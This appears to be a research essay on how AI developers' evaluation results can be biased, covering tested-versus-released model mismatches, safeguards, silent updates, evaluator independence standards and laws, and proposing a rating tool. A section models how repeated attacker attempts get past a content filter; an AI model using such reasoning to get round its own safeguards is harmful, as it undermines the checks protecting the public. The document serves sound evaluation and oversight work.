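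In a response reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed their policies and added the released version. That version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

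Meta partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by attributing the leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". But in the same sentence, Meta used that score to advertise Maverick's performance for its price. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, though Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

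Meta also tested many private variants before the launch, which is a separate source of bias. Even if it had built only one customised model and submitted it once, the score would have been for a model that customers couldn't get. A rater could accept 1417 as a fair score for the experimental version and still rate that score at high risk of bias as evidence about the released version.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

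The gap in o3's scores is harder to explain. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded. The next-best model scored about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own score for the released model, which was about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

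o3 may have scored lower than initially promised because OpenAI had changed the model. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and practical use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

Another is the computing budget. Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing power spent on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes 25% as probably an upper bound and says that OpenAI also published a lower-bound score in December. Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used more computing power than Epoch did, or a better internal harness, but couldn't be sure because it took no part in OpenAI's tests.

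The problems had also changed. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used 290. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap in scores. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45, so if the 290 included all of those 180, it would score at least 15.5% (45 out of 290) even if it failed every new problem.

A different benchmark shows a similar drop on an unchanged set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the o3 preview that the foundation tested the previous December with the model OpenAI released. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and said that customers couldn't get as much computing power as the preview had used.

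This still doesn't show how much each change mattered. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released model on it directly. Testing the released model at its high reasoning setting might have helped separate the effects, but at that setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it finished tended to be easier, and if the unanswered ones count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, but a developer wanting a high score could have advertised the 82%.

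Chen's claim in December may well have been accurate for the model he described, but it became misleading as a description of o3 when OpenAI released a different model under the same name. A rater in December could have recorded only that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the company would release. By late April the mismatch was public, so the rating should have changed. Ratings of pre-release tests therefore need a date and a review after launch.

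### Testing with safeguards on or off

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures its capability. To measure the product's risk to the public, testers need to leave the safeguards on and try as hard as an attacker would to get past them.

Suppose the coding model can solve nine of the forty hacking tasks with its safeguards off. The product has a filter that blocks 95% of hacking attempts, and the model always solves those nine tasks when an attempt gets through. An evaluator who tries each task once with the filter on will see 0.45 successes on average, and none about 63% of the time. An attacker who tries each task 50 times will get through at least once on about 92% of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and so solve about eight of the nine. This assumes that the filter blocks each attempt independently and that the developer doesn't ban the attacker's account.

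If the evaluator reports no successes and doesn't mention the filter, readers may conclude that the model can't hack. They would be badly wrong if someone found a reliable way around the filter or stole the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls it selective disclosure to report only results with safeguards on, because this makes a model look less dangerous than it might be after release. Readers also can't tell whether a low score reflects limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards that the testers barely tried to break.

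Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If the evaluator reports nine successes without mentioning that the safeguards were off, readers may think that any customer can get this help on the first try. With both scores, readers can see from the difference how much depends on the safeguards.

"Safeguards off" can also mean several things. A filter is usually a separate program that a developer can switch off, but refusal training changes the model itself, so removing it takes a differently trained version. If the evaluators turn off only the filter, the model may still refuse some tasks, and they may count those refusals as failures. A report should list each safeguard separately. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards is usually more relevant, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing.

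### Changes after release

A developer can change a product's safeguards after release without changing the model. Suppose customers complain that the filter blocks legitimate work, and the developer loosens it so that it blocks only 80% of attempts. The average number of successes with one try per task then rises from 0.45 to 1.8. The system card would still contain the old result, and the product would still have the same name.

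Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update if the developer doesn't disclose it. They think current governance rules mostly cover changes to the model and miss many changes to the surrounding system, including its filters, system prompts, tools and routing. They propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or a new test: a change in what the model can do, a measurable drift in its behaviour, and the replacement of a component.

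A later change can also make an old report too alarming. If evaluators find a way around the safeguards and the developer blocks it the next day, their result no longer describes the product. But readers need independent evidence that the fix works, which they didn't get for GPT-5.5.

### How much developers and evaluators disclose

Developers publish many test results but little that connects them to a particular product. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results and six compared the safety of different versions. None published enough for an outsider to check that the model on sale was the one in the safety documents. On the paper's overall 37-point disclosure scale, OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured what companies disclosed,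 so it can't show how often the tested and released models differed.

The largest audit suggests that outsiders seldom get even the basic settings. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure in their Evaluation Cards database, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the answer length limit from 95.6%. For benchmarks that test AI agents, every entry lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The database relies partly on automatic converters and leaderboards, so it may have missed some settings that developers described in prose.

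Reports on dangerous abilities contain more detail, though still not enough to reconstruct a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none gave full details of elicitation. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so the comparison may make the industry's reporting look better than it is. The researchers thought reporting was improving.

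Problems remained in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then changed it to 2%, and then back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of this test and omitted even the number of questions.

OpenAI also raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later said the higher score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for that model, and that it was considering going back to 5.5%. The announcement did warn that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Some of the changes helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said it was trying to give its best estimate of the performance available to customers. A short note beside each changed score explaining how the new test differed would have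 let readers judge the changes for themselves.

Epoch AI's public log is a good example of how to document changes to an evaluation. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit on FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out. It recorded the change under a new version number and retested a selection of recent models. Readers can therefore see that scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

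### What the evaluation institutes advise

The institutes' international network published its first guidance document in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Among other things, it advises them to record:

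- the model version, and which company's servers ran it
- the reasoning effort and the number of attempts
- temperature and similar settings
- the prompts, the scoring method and the version of the test code
- whether safeguards were on or off, the reason for that choice, and any attempts to get around them

The server matters because some companies run compressed versions of a model, or allow it less text, which can make it less capable. To catch this, the network recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating large differences. This is sensible but could introduce bias, because if evaluators look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer, their results will tend to move towards the developer's. To avoid this, they would also need to check some of the results that agree.

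The guidance doesn't fully cover tests of AI agents, and it leaves out attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. These are important parts of a hacking evaluation, so a report on one could follow the guidance and still be inadequate.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It says the model details should be full enough for others to repeat the test or work out whether it applies to their own use.

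ISED recommends openness by default but would let evaluators withhold dangerous test questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. It would also let them share more with trusted bodies than with the public. These exceptions are not a strong reason to hide which checkpoint they tested or whether a filter was on, since an attacker learns little from either fact. Where a developer has a good reason for secrecy, STREAM suggests sharing the detail with an independent body that can publicly confirm it.

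### Missing information and known mismatches

A developer might claim that its released coding model is no great help to hackers because it solved only four of the forty tasks. If the report doesn't identify the version or the safeguards tested, a rater doesn't know whether that result applies to the released model. If the report shows that the evaluators tested something else, the rater can often work out the direction of the mismatch.

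| What the report shows about the test | What it means for the developer's claim |
|---|---|
| The released version, safeguards off | No bias from a mismatch |
| Nothing about the version or safeguards | Uncertain, since there may or may not be a mismatch |
| An earlier checkpoint that was worse at coding | The released model probably looks safer than it is |
| An earlier checkpoint that was better at hacking | The claim is stronger, because even the more capable version solved only four |
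| The released version, with a filter on and one attempt per task | The model probably looks less capable than it is, and the product may look safer than it is |

Some mismatches are too minor to require repeating the test, such as a spelling correction made to the system prompt afterward. A rater has to judge whether the difference could plausibly change the conclusion, and the developer usually has the best evidence on this. It could, for example, run both versions on a small sample of the tasks and publish the two scores.

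A tool could reward secrecy if it treated known mismatches more harshly than missing information. The same problem arises with evaluators who admit to pressure from developers. But a developer that discloses a mismatch can avoid the bias by limiting its claim to the checkpoint it tested, which wouldn't remove the uncertainty if it hadn't said which version that was. Raters could also ask a developer for this missing information and publish the reply, or note the lack of one, beside the rating.

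## What existing standards and laws ask for

Evaluators, developers and governments have started writing down conditions for outside evaluations of AI models. A rater could check some of these from an evaluation report, such as whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer. Others depend on words like "sufficient" or "appropriate", which two careful raters could easily interpret differently.

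### AEF-1, the evaluators' standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Some of these organisations test models for developers, so they helped to write rules that they now have to meet. AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Adan and colleagues summarise what AEF-1 requires on access and autonomy. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped write the standard, explains how it meets each of the standard's five parts.

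| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | How SecureBio meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries, ideally access to the model's internals, with enough computing power and time | Asks for a version close to the one due for release, and one without safety filters or safety fine-tuning |
| Conflicts of interest | No organisational or financial control by the developer, and disclosure of potential conflicts | Sometimes lets companies cover its costs, but never takes money that depends on the results |
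| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides on scope, methods and presentation | Writes its own public reports, after the developer has had a chance to point out confidential information |
| Transparency | A clear account of methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model configurations and dates of access |
| Sensitive information | Protection for dangerous or proprietary details | Says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |

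The time requirement is hard to rate because someone has to decide how much time is enough. In practice the evaluator decides, often after the developer has set the dates. Counting the days would be easier, as a rater could do with Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3.

SecureBio also has its own rules that would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular questions. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest.

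SecureBio says it follows these practices in every model assessment, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August risk report. That review may not count as a model assessment. Even so, adopting AEF-1 commits only the evaluator. The evaluator can insist on writing its own conclusions, but the developer may still have a contractual right to block their publication.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest questions

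In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules. One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there can truthfully answer no.

This happened when METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still no. Bak-Coleman cites disclosures in METR's report, so METR apparently told its readers more than the question required. There is no sign that the talks softened the main result, since METR's estimate was less reassuring than Anthropic's. But a reader who saw only the checklist would not have known to consider that possibility.

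The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1 could easily close the gap by using a similar period and adding job offers under discussion.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rater should still record a rival's stake, because it could bias the result towards finding more faults, the opposite of the bias expected from the developer's own money.

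In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected to the forum itself, arguing that its members have close ties to the AI industry and to charities linked with effective altruism. He has strong views himself, and calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" one. Those views don't affect whether the checklist misses job offers, which anyone can confirm by reading the question.

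The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it. This covers rivals as well as the company under test, though it's unclear whether a minority stake like Anthropic's would count as owning. Developers could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work on risk.

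*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists company-managed devices and activity logs among the possible security measures for evaluators working inside a company, but warns that too much control over the evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. A developer that can read the notes may learn which findings to dispute before the evaluators have settled on them. A rater could reasonably ask who was able to read the notes.

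### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, including their security and decision-making. The level indicates how much the auditors had to take on trust.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
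- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

The AAL scale is closer to a risk-of-bias rating than AEF-1 is, because a company has more room to distort an audit that relies on its word. But the level applies to the audit as a whole and doesn't indicate the direction of any bias. A reader who knows that an audit reached AAL-1 doesn't know whether its hacking score is more likely to be too low or too high.

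Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period for people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. This would cover recent employees, whom AEF-1's question misses.

Their most useful idea for a rating tool is that an audit report should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding should lapse as soon as one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, if auditors judged the coding model safe because of its filter, that finding would lapse when the developer loosened the filter, even if nobody had proved that the product had become dangerous. This only works if the developer tells somebody about the change.

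The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might do such audits. They stand to benefit from demand for outside audits, but they also have more experience than most people with what goes wrong in them.

### What developers have agreed to do

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers that sign to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

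The second exception depends heavily on what "qualified" and "independent" mean, which the EU was still working out in 2026. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what the Code should require of outside evaluators, and the Commission's AI Office has since published a report on the workshop. Until both terms have settled definitions, a developer could reject a demanding evaluator as unqualified, and a rater would find it hard to say that the developer was wrong.

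The Code is stronger on records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must document external evaluations in a detailed report on each model and keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. These documents could become as useful as the regulators' files that let Jefferson and colleagues check drug trials, but for now they are of little use to outside raters, who have no right to see them.

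The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described how its member companies use outside assessors but set no requirements. Its report distinguishes three jobs an assessor might do: confirm the developer's own results, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. An assessor who supplies expertise is helping with the developer's internal testing, so a rater shouldn't treat the result as an independent check. The report even allows company staff to do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests.

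The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, which is nearly the opposite of the employee-like access in the evaluators' open letter. There are good security reasons for this limit, but someone has to decide what is necessary, and an evaluator can't argue for access to a document it doesn't know exists. The report sets no terms for payment or publication, and lists funding models and rules for sharing findings as future work.

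According to the report, assessors often repeat tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This practice would help a great deal when developers test their own models. In the earlier example of a developer that reported the lowest of five hacking scores, a single repeat by an outsider would reach the limit of seven about 71% of the time.

### The law so far

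Article 92 of the EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the Code. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether it is complying with the law. The Commission can also do this to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The developer therefore wouldn't choose the evaluator or decide whether to grant it access.

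*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a body that would set standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI and regularly review whether outside evaluators are fit to do them. It would also audit the methods and results of tests from developers, the AI Office and outsiders. The body would in effect do part of a rater's job, with better access to the evidence.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists five relevant US state laws as of October 2026. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits. Enacted in July 2026, it says large frontier AI developers must have an independent audit on catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. A company usually pays for its own audit, so the effect of this rule depends largely on whether an auditor's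 fee counts against its independence.

Developers can also release several models between yearly audits. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart. Auditors could examine one model carefully and not reach the others until months after their release.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use these verifiers. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register will list auditors, not audits, so it won't show when a developer has blocked a report.

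Connecticut's May 2026 law sets up a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable, so who chooses the verifier matters more. Virginia has only commissioned a study. The FRONTIER AI Act, which was still a bill in Congress in October, would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

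The federal government relies on a voluntary pledge for now. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore pick their auditors a month before anyone has set the standards that the auditors would presumably check.

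### What a rater could check

The table sorts the main requirements by whether a rater could answer them from documents. These include contracts, which developers rarely publish.

| Condition | Checkable in documents | Needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing before release | Illinois SB 315: did an independent audit take place this year? EU Code: does the model report document outside evaluations? | EU Code: was the model really as safe as an earlier one? |
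| Payment and selection | AEF-1: does anyone on the team also work for the developer or a direct competitor? Open letter: did any payment depend on the findings? | AEF-1: did the developer have financial control? Illinois SB 315: is the auditor financially independent? |
| Control over publication | Open letter: does the contract limit redactions to the listed reasons and to a fixed period? | AEF-1: did the evaluator really control the presentation? |
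| Access and time | AEF-1: could the evaluators send open-ended queries? | AEF-1: was there enough time? EU Code: was access "appropriate"? Frontier Model Forum: what was the minimum necessary? |
| Model version and safeguards | SecureBio's practice: does the report list the configurations tested and the dates of access? | Frontier Model Forum: was the version representative? Assurance levels: do the assumptions still hold? |

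Most of the checkable questions about payment concern formal ties. The requirements for access and time are the vaguest, although a standard could easily specify a number of days.

The biggest gap is in self-testing. None of these instruments appears to require a public list of all test runs, so a developer could complete its yearly audit, document every outside evaluation, and still publish only the best of its own runs. As a partial remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that outside evaluators record a plan before testing and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. A developer could do the same for its internal tests. The paper also proposes making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company can't gain by withholding information.

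### Meeting a standard and getting an accurate result

A standard like AEF-1 sets a minimum for how evaluators and developers should work together. An evaluation can meet that standard and still produce a badly biased result, so compliance doesn't determine the risk-of-bias rating, which concerns a single result. Cochrane keeps TACIT separate from RoB 2 for a similar reason.

Suppose an outside team has ten business days to test the coding model. It takes no money, sends whatever prompts it likes, chooses its own methods and controls its report. The team thinks ten days is enough, so it completes the AEF-1 checklist without recording any problem. It then reports that the model can solve nine of the forty hacking tasks but not the other 31.

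If the nine successes are genuine, a rater should judge the claim that the model can solve at least nine to be at low risk of bias from the short window, because more time could only have added successes and nine is already above the limit of seven. The claim about the other 31 is at high risk if the team made only ten attempts at each, because that is too few to rule out rare successes.

An evaluation can also break AEF-1's rule against control by the developer and still produce an accurate score. For example, a developer might own a testing company that runs the released model on a public coding benchmark. If a program marks the answers, the company publishes all of them, and two unconnected teams get the same score with the same settings, the score is probably accurate, even though the arrangement clearly breaks the rule. A rater would still have to mark down any broader claim about the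 model's coding ability if the developer picked the benchmark because its model does well on it.

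## Turning the conditions into questions and a rating

Standards such as AEF-1 don't rate individual results. The domain built here would, but it is an illustration, not a published tool. Some of its cut-offs are arbitrary, and different ones could also be reasonable.

### One domain or scattered questions

A full rating tool would already cover most of the ways a developer can distort a result. Giving the model too few attempts would count under elicitation, lenient marking under measurement, and reporting only the best of several runs under selective reporting. A careful rater would catch these problems regardless of who caused them, which is roughly what Sterne wanted for drug trials. Spreading the questions across these domains also makes it harder to mark down a result just because of which company produced it.

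Raters often can't see what happened during an evaluation. If a developer runs a test privately and publishes one score, a rater would note missing details under elicitation, measurement and selective reporting, but none of those notes would show that one company with a launch date controlled all three. A single domain would also save work, because raters can answer many of the questions from the contract and the funding statement.

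A single domain seems better while developers publish so few records, provided its questions cover what the developer was able to do and not just who paid. Payment alone therefore can't make a result high risk, which puts this version somewhere between Bero's position and Sterne's.

### Rating each result or the whole evaluation

Rating a whole evaluation once is much quicker than rating its figures separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model launched in November 2026, has a table of figures comparing up to five models on 14 benchmarks, and rating each one could take days.

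But the rows of that table come from different sources. Anthropic ran a robotics benchmark internally, while outsiders grade the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. On a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench, the table lists 76.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. A single rating for the whole table would overstate the risk of bias for some rows or understate it for others.

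It is better to rate each result, but to answer the questions about payment, choice of evaluator and publication only once per evaluation. Raters can also skip results that nobody relies on.

### Counting selective reporting once

If a developer runs the hacking test five times and publishes the lowest score, a rater could mark the result down twice, once for developer influence and once for selective reporting. In his 2013 talk, Sterne showed draft questions from another tool about whether researchers had picked a result from several measurements, analyses or subgroups. The AI equivalents are several runs, ways of scoring the same answers, or subsets of the tasks.

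Those questions work no matter who did the picking, which is a good reason to keep them in a general domain. But a domain on developer influence would be odd if it ignored the private variants on Chatbot Arena. The simplest solution is to assign each case by who made the choice:

- If the developer or sponsor picked the score, count it under developer influence only.
- If an independent evaluator picked it for its own reasons, count it under selective reporting only.
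- If a whole result or report is missing, don't mark down the results that remain. Record the gap once for the whole collection of evidence.

### When the developer holds the missing information

RoB 2 usually treats missing information as a reason for some concern. Arguably, the rating should be harsher when the developer has the information and could publish it in a sentence. A developer that ran the hacking test only once has good reason to say so. If it doesn't, readers may infer that it ran the test at least twice. A developer that ran it twice then has reason to disclose that, to avoid being suspected of running it twenty times. If everyone reasoned this way, only developers with unfavorable answers would stay silent.

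People also leave out details from habit or because of a contract. METR's confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets, so an evaluator may not be free to answer a rater's question. Missing details are so common that a rule treating every gap as a bad answer would fail almost every evaluation.

In this domain, an answer of "no information" leads to a rating of "some concerns" in most cases. The rater then asks the developer or evaluator for the missing fact and publishes the reply. If the developer refuses, or doesn't answer within 20 business days, the rater changes "no information" to "no". If an evaluator replies that a confidentiality clause prevents it from answering, the rater asks the developer to lift the clause and treats a refusal the same way. A developer with a real secret can avoid the "no" by letting an independent body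 check the fact and confirm it publicly.

### The ten questions

The rater first writes down the claim, the date and the direction the developer would prefer. Recording the claim matters because two claims based on the same test can deserve different ratings, as did the claims about the coding model's nine solved and 31 unsolved hacking tasks.

The possible answers to every question are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. "Yes" is always the reassuring answer. A rater answers questions 3, 4, 6 and 7 once per evaluation, and they don't apply if the developer tested its own model without outsiders.

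| Question | Document that would settle it | Likely effect if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did someone other than the developer run the model and score its answers? | Run logs and description of methods | Moves the result in the developer's preferred direction |
| 2. Was this the only score, or did a rule set before testing determine which score to report? | Dated plan, or list of all runs | Moves it in the developer's preferred direction |
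| 3. Did the evaluator get less than 10% of its yearly income, including free tokens, from the developer or a competitor? | Accounts and funding statement | Favours the developer, or counts against it if a competitor paid |
| 4. Did someone other than the developer choose the evaluator? | Contract | Favours the developer |
| 5. Were the tasks and answers hidden from the developer? | Agreement on who owns and can see the test | Raises scores for useful abilities, and could lower them for dangerous ones |
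| 6. Was the developer unable to block or reword the findings? | Publication clause | Favours the developer |
| 7. Does the report describe what the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it? | Redaction statement | Usually makes the model or company look safer |
| 8. Did the developer allow the access and time that the claim requires? | Access agreement, with dates | Usually makes the model look less capable |
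| 9. Does the report identify the model version, settings and safeguards? | System card or evaluator's report | Unknown |
| 10. Does the claim stay within what the evaluators tested? | The report and the developer's release notes | Depends on the mismatch |

The 10% figure in question 3 has no special justification, but two raters are more likely to agree on a number than on whether an evaluator is "financially independent". Question 6 counts a right to withdraw from the evaluation before publication as a right to block, because either can keep results from readers.

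Question 8 is the hardest to make factual. When the claim is that the model can't do something dangerous, the rater can use AL1 as the minimum standard. AL1 is the lowest access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues, and it requires at least 20 business days. Testing through public access would usually fall short of AL1, because the safeguards are on and usage limits may prevent enough attempts. For a claim that the model *can* do something, a test in which it did so was long enough.

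### The decision rule

The rater applies these steps in order, treating "probably yes" as yes and "probably no" as no.

1. Set aside any "no" or "no information" that could not have pushed the result towards the claim. If the direction is unclear, keep the answer.
2. Change any answers that a safeguard has made out of date (the table below explains how).
3. Rate the result **high risk** if at least one of these is true:
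   - The developer picked the score from several after seeing them (question 2).
   - The developer could block or reword the findings (question 6).
   - The developer withheld access or time that the claim requires (question 8).
   - The claim goes beyond what the evaluators tested, in a way that could change the conclusion (question 10).
   - The developer ran or scored the test itself (question 1), and there is no information on whether it picked the score (question 2).
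   - The developer chose the evaluator and supplied at least 10% of its income (questions 3 and 4), and scoring the answers takes judgement.
4. Rate it **low risk** if all the remaining answers are yes or not applicable.
5. Rate it **some concerns** in every other case.

As in RoB 2, the rater can override the outcome but has to write down the reason.

Step 1 prevents the rule from penalising a result for a bias it can't have, such as marking down a genuine success because testing time was short. In step 3, payment counts only when combined with choosing the evaluator. This fits the evidence from drug trials, where a funder's influence seemed to matter more than its payment, and from Gujarat, where the plants both chose and paid their auditors.

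Three safeguards can improve the rating.

| Safeguard | Answers it can change to yes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration: an outside body holds a dated plan with the tasks, settings, number of runs and pass mark, and the tester followed it | 2 | Tasks that were too hard, or weak elicitation written into the plan |
| Open data: the tester publishes the tasks, every answer from every run, and the marks | 2, 3 and 4 | Successes the model would have had with more attempts |
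| Independent replication: a team that the developer neither paid nor chose repeats the test on the same version and gets a similar score | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | Training on the test questions, access limits that both teams shared, or a claim that goes too far |

Open data can settle the questions about payment and selection because anyone can re-mark the answers and check for leniency. Replication requires a new test. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for example, takes its results from the benchmark's own public rankings, so a matching score there doesn't confirm the original.

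Suppose the coding model's developer runs the forty hacking tasks itself and reports six successes, just under its limit of seven. With no plan or list of runs, the result is rated at high risk of bias. If the developer had registered a plan and followed it, the rating would be "some concerns". If an independent team then got a similar score with enough time and access, the rating could fall to low.

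Most results on dangerous abilities in current system cards would probably be rated at high risk of bias under this rule, because developers run the tests themselves and rarely publish a detailed plan. This limits how well the rule can distinguish between those results. But registering a plan takes little work compared with training a model, and it would address a complaint that outsiders already make. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card for Mythos 5.2, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

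A high-risk result can still be correct. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, the score it reported on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond would have been rated high risk unless Z.ai had also published a plan or a list of runs. CAISI later reproduced the score, so it had been about right from the start. The reproduction would have improved the rating only to "some concerns", because developers can see the benchmark's questions.

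### Why adding up points works badly

A simpler rule that gave one point for each "yes" could rate an inflated score above an accurate one. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants of a model to an independent leaderboard and publishes only the best score. The test meets every other condition, so the result gets nine points out of ten, even though picking the best of 27 has inflated the score. Another evaluator runs a single planned test but doesn't disclose its income, who chose it or who had seen the tasks. Its result gets seven points, although the score may be accurate.

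Weights could fix this example, but someone would have to decide how many undisclosed incomes are as bad as one hidden selection, without data to base that on. Some questions also overlap. An evaluator's income, its selection and its freedom to publish may all depend on the same contract, so a points system could count one relationship three times.

Points would also let a developer offset a serious problem with easy improvements. For example, it could keep its veto over the report and make up the lost points by naming the model version and listing the settings. And a total hides the direction of bias. Leaked test questions can raise a coding score and a short testing window can lower it, but a points system would deduct for both.

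### Three cases

The table gives one possible set of answers for three cases from 2026. The METR column covers only the terms of the engagement, so it leaves out the questions that depend on particular tests.

| Question | Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders ran and scored it | Probably yes | Not rated | Yes |
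| 2. Only score, or chosen by a prior rule | No information | Not rated | Probably yes |
| 3. Under 10% of income | No information | No information | No information |
| 4. Someone else chose the evaluator | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| 5. Tasks hidden | Probably yes | Not rated | Probably no |
| 6. Developer couldn't block or reword | Probably yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
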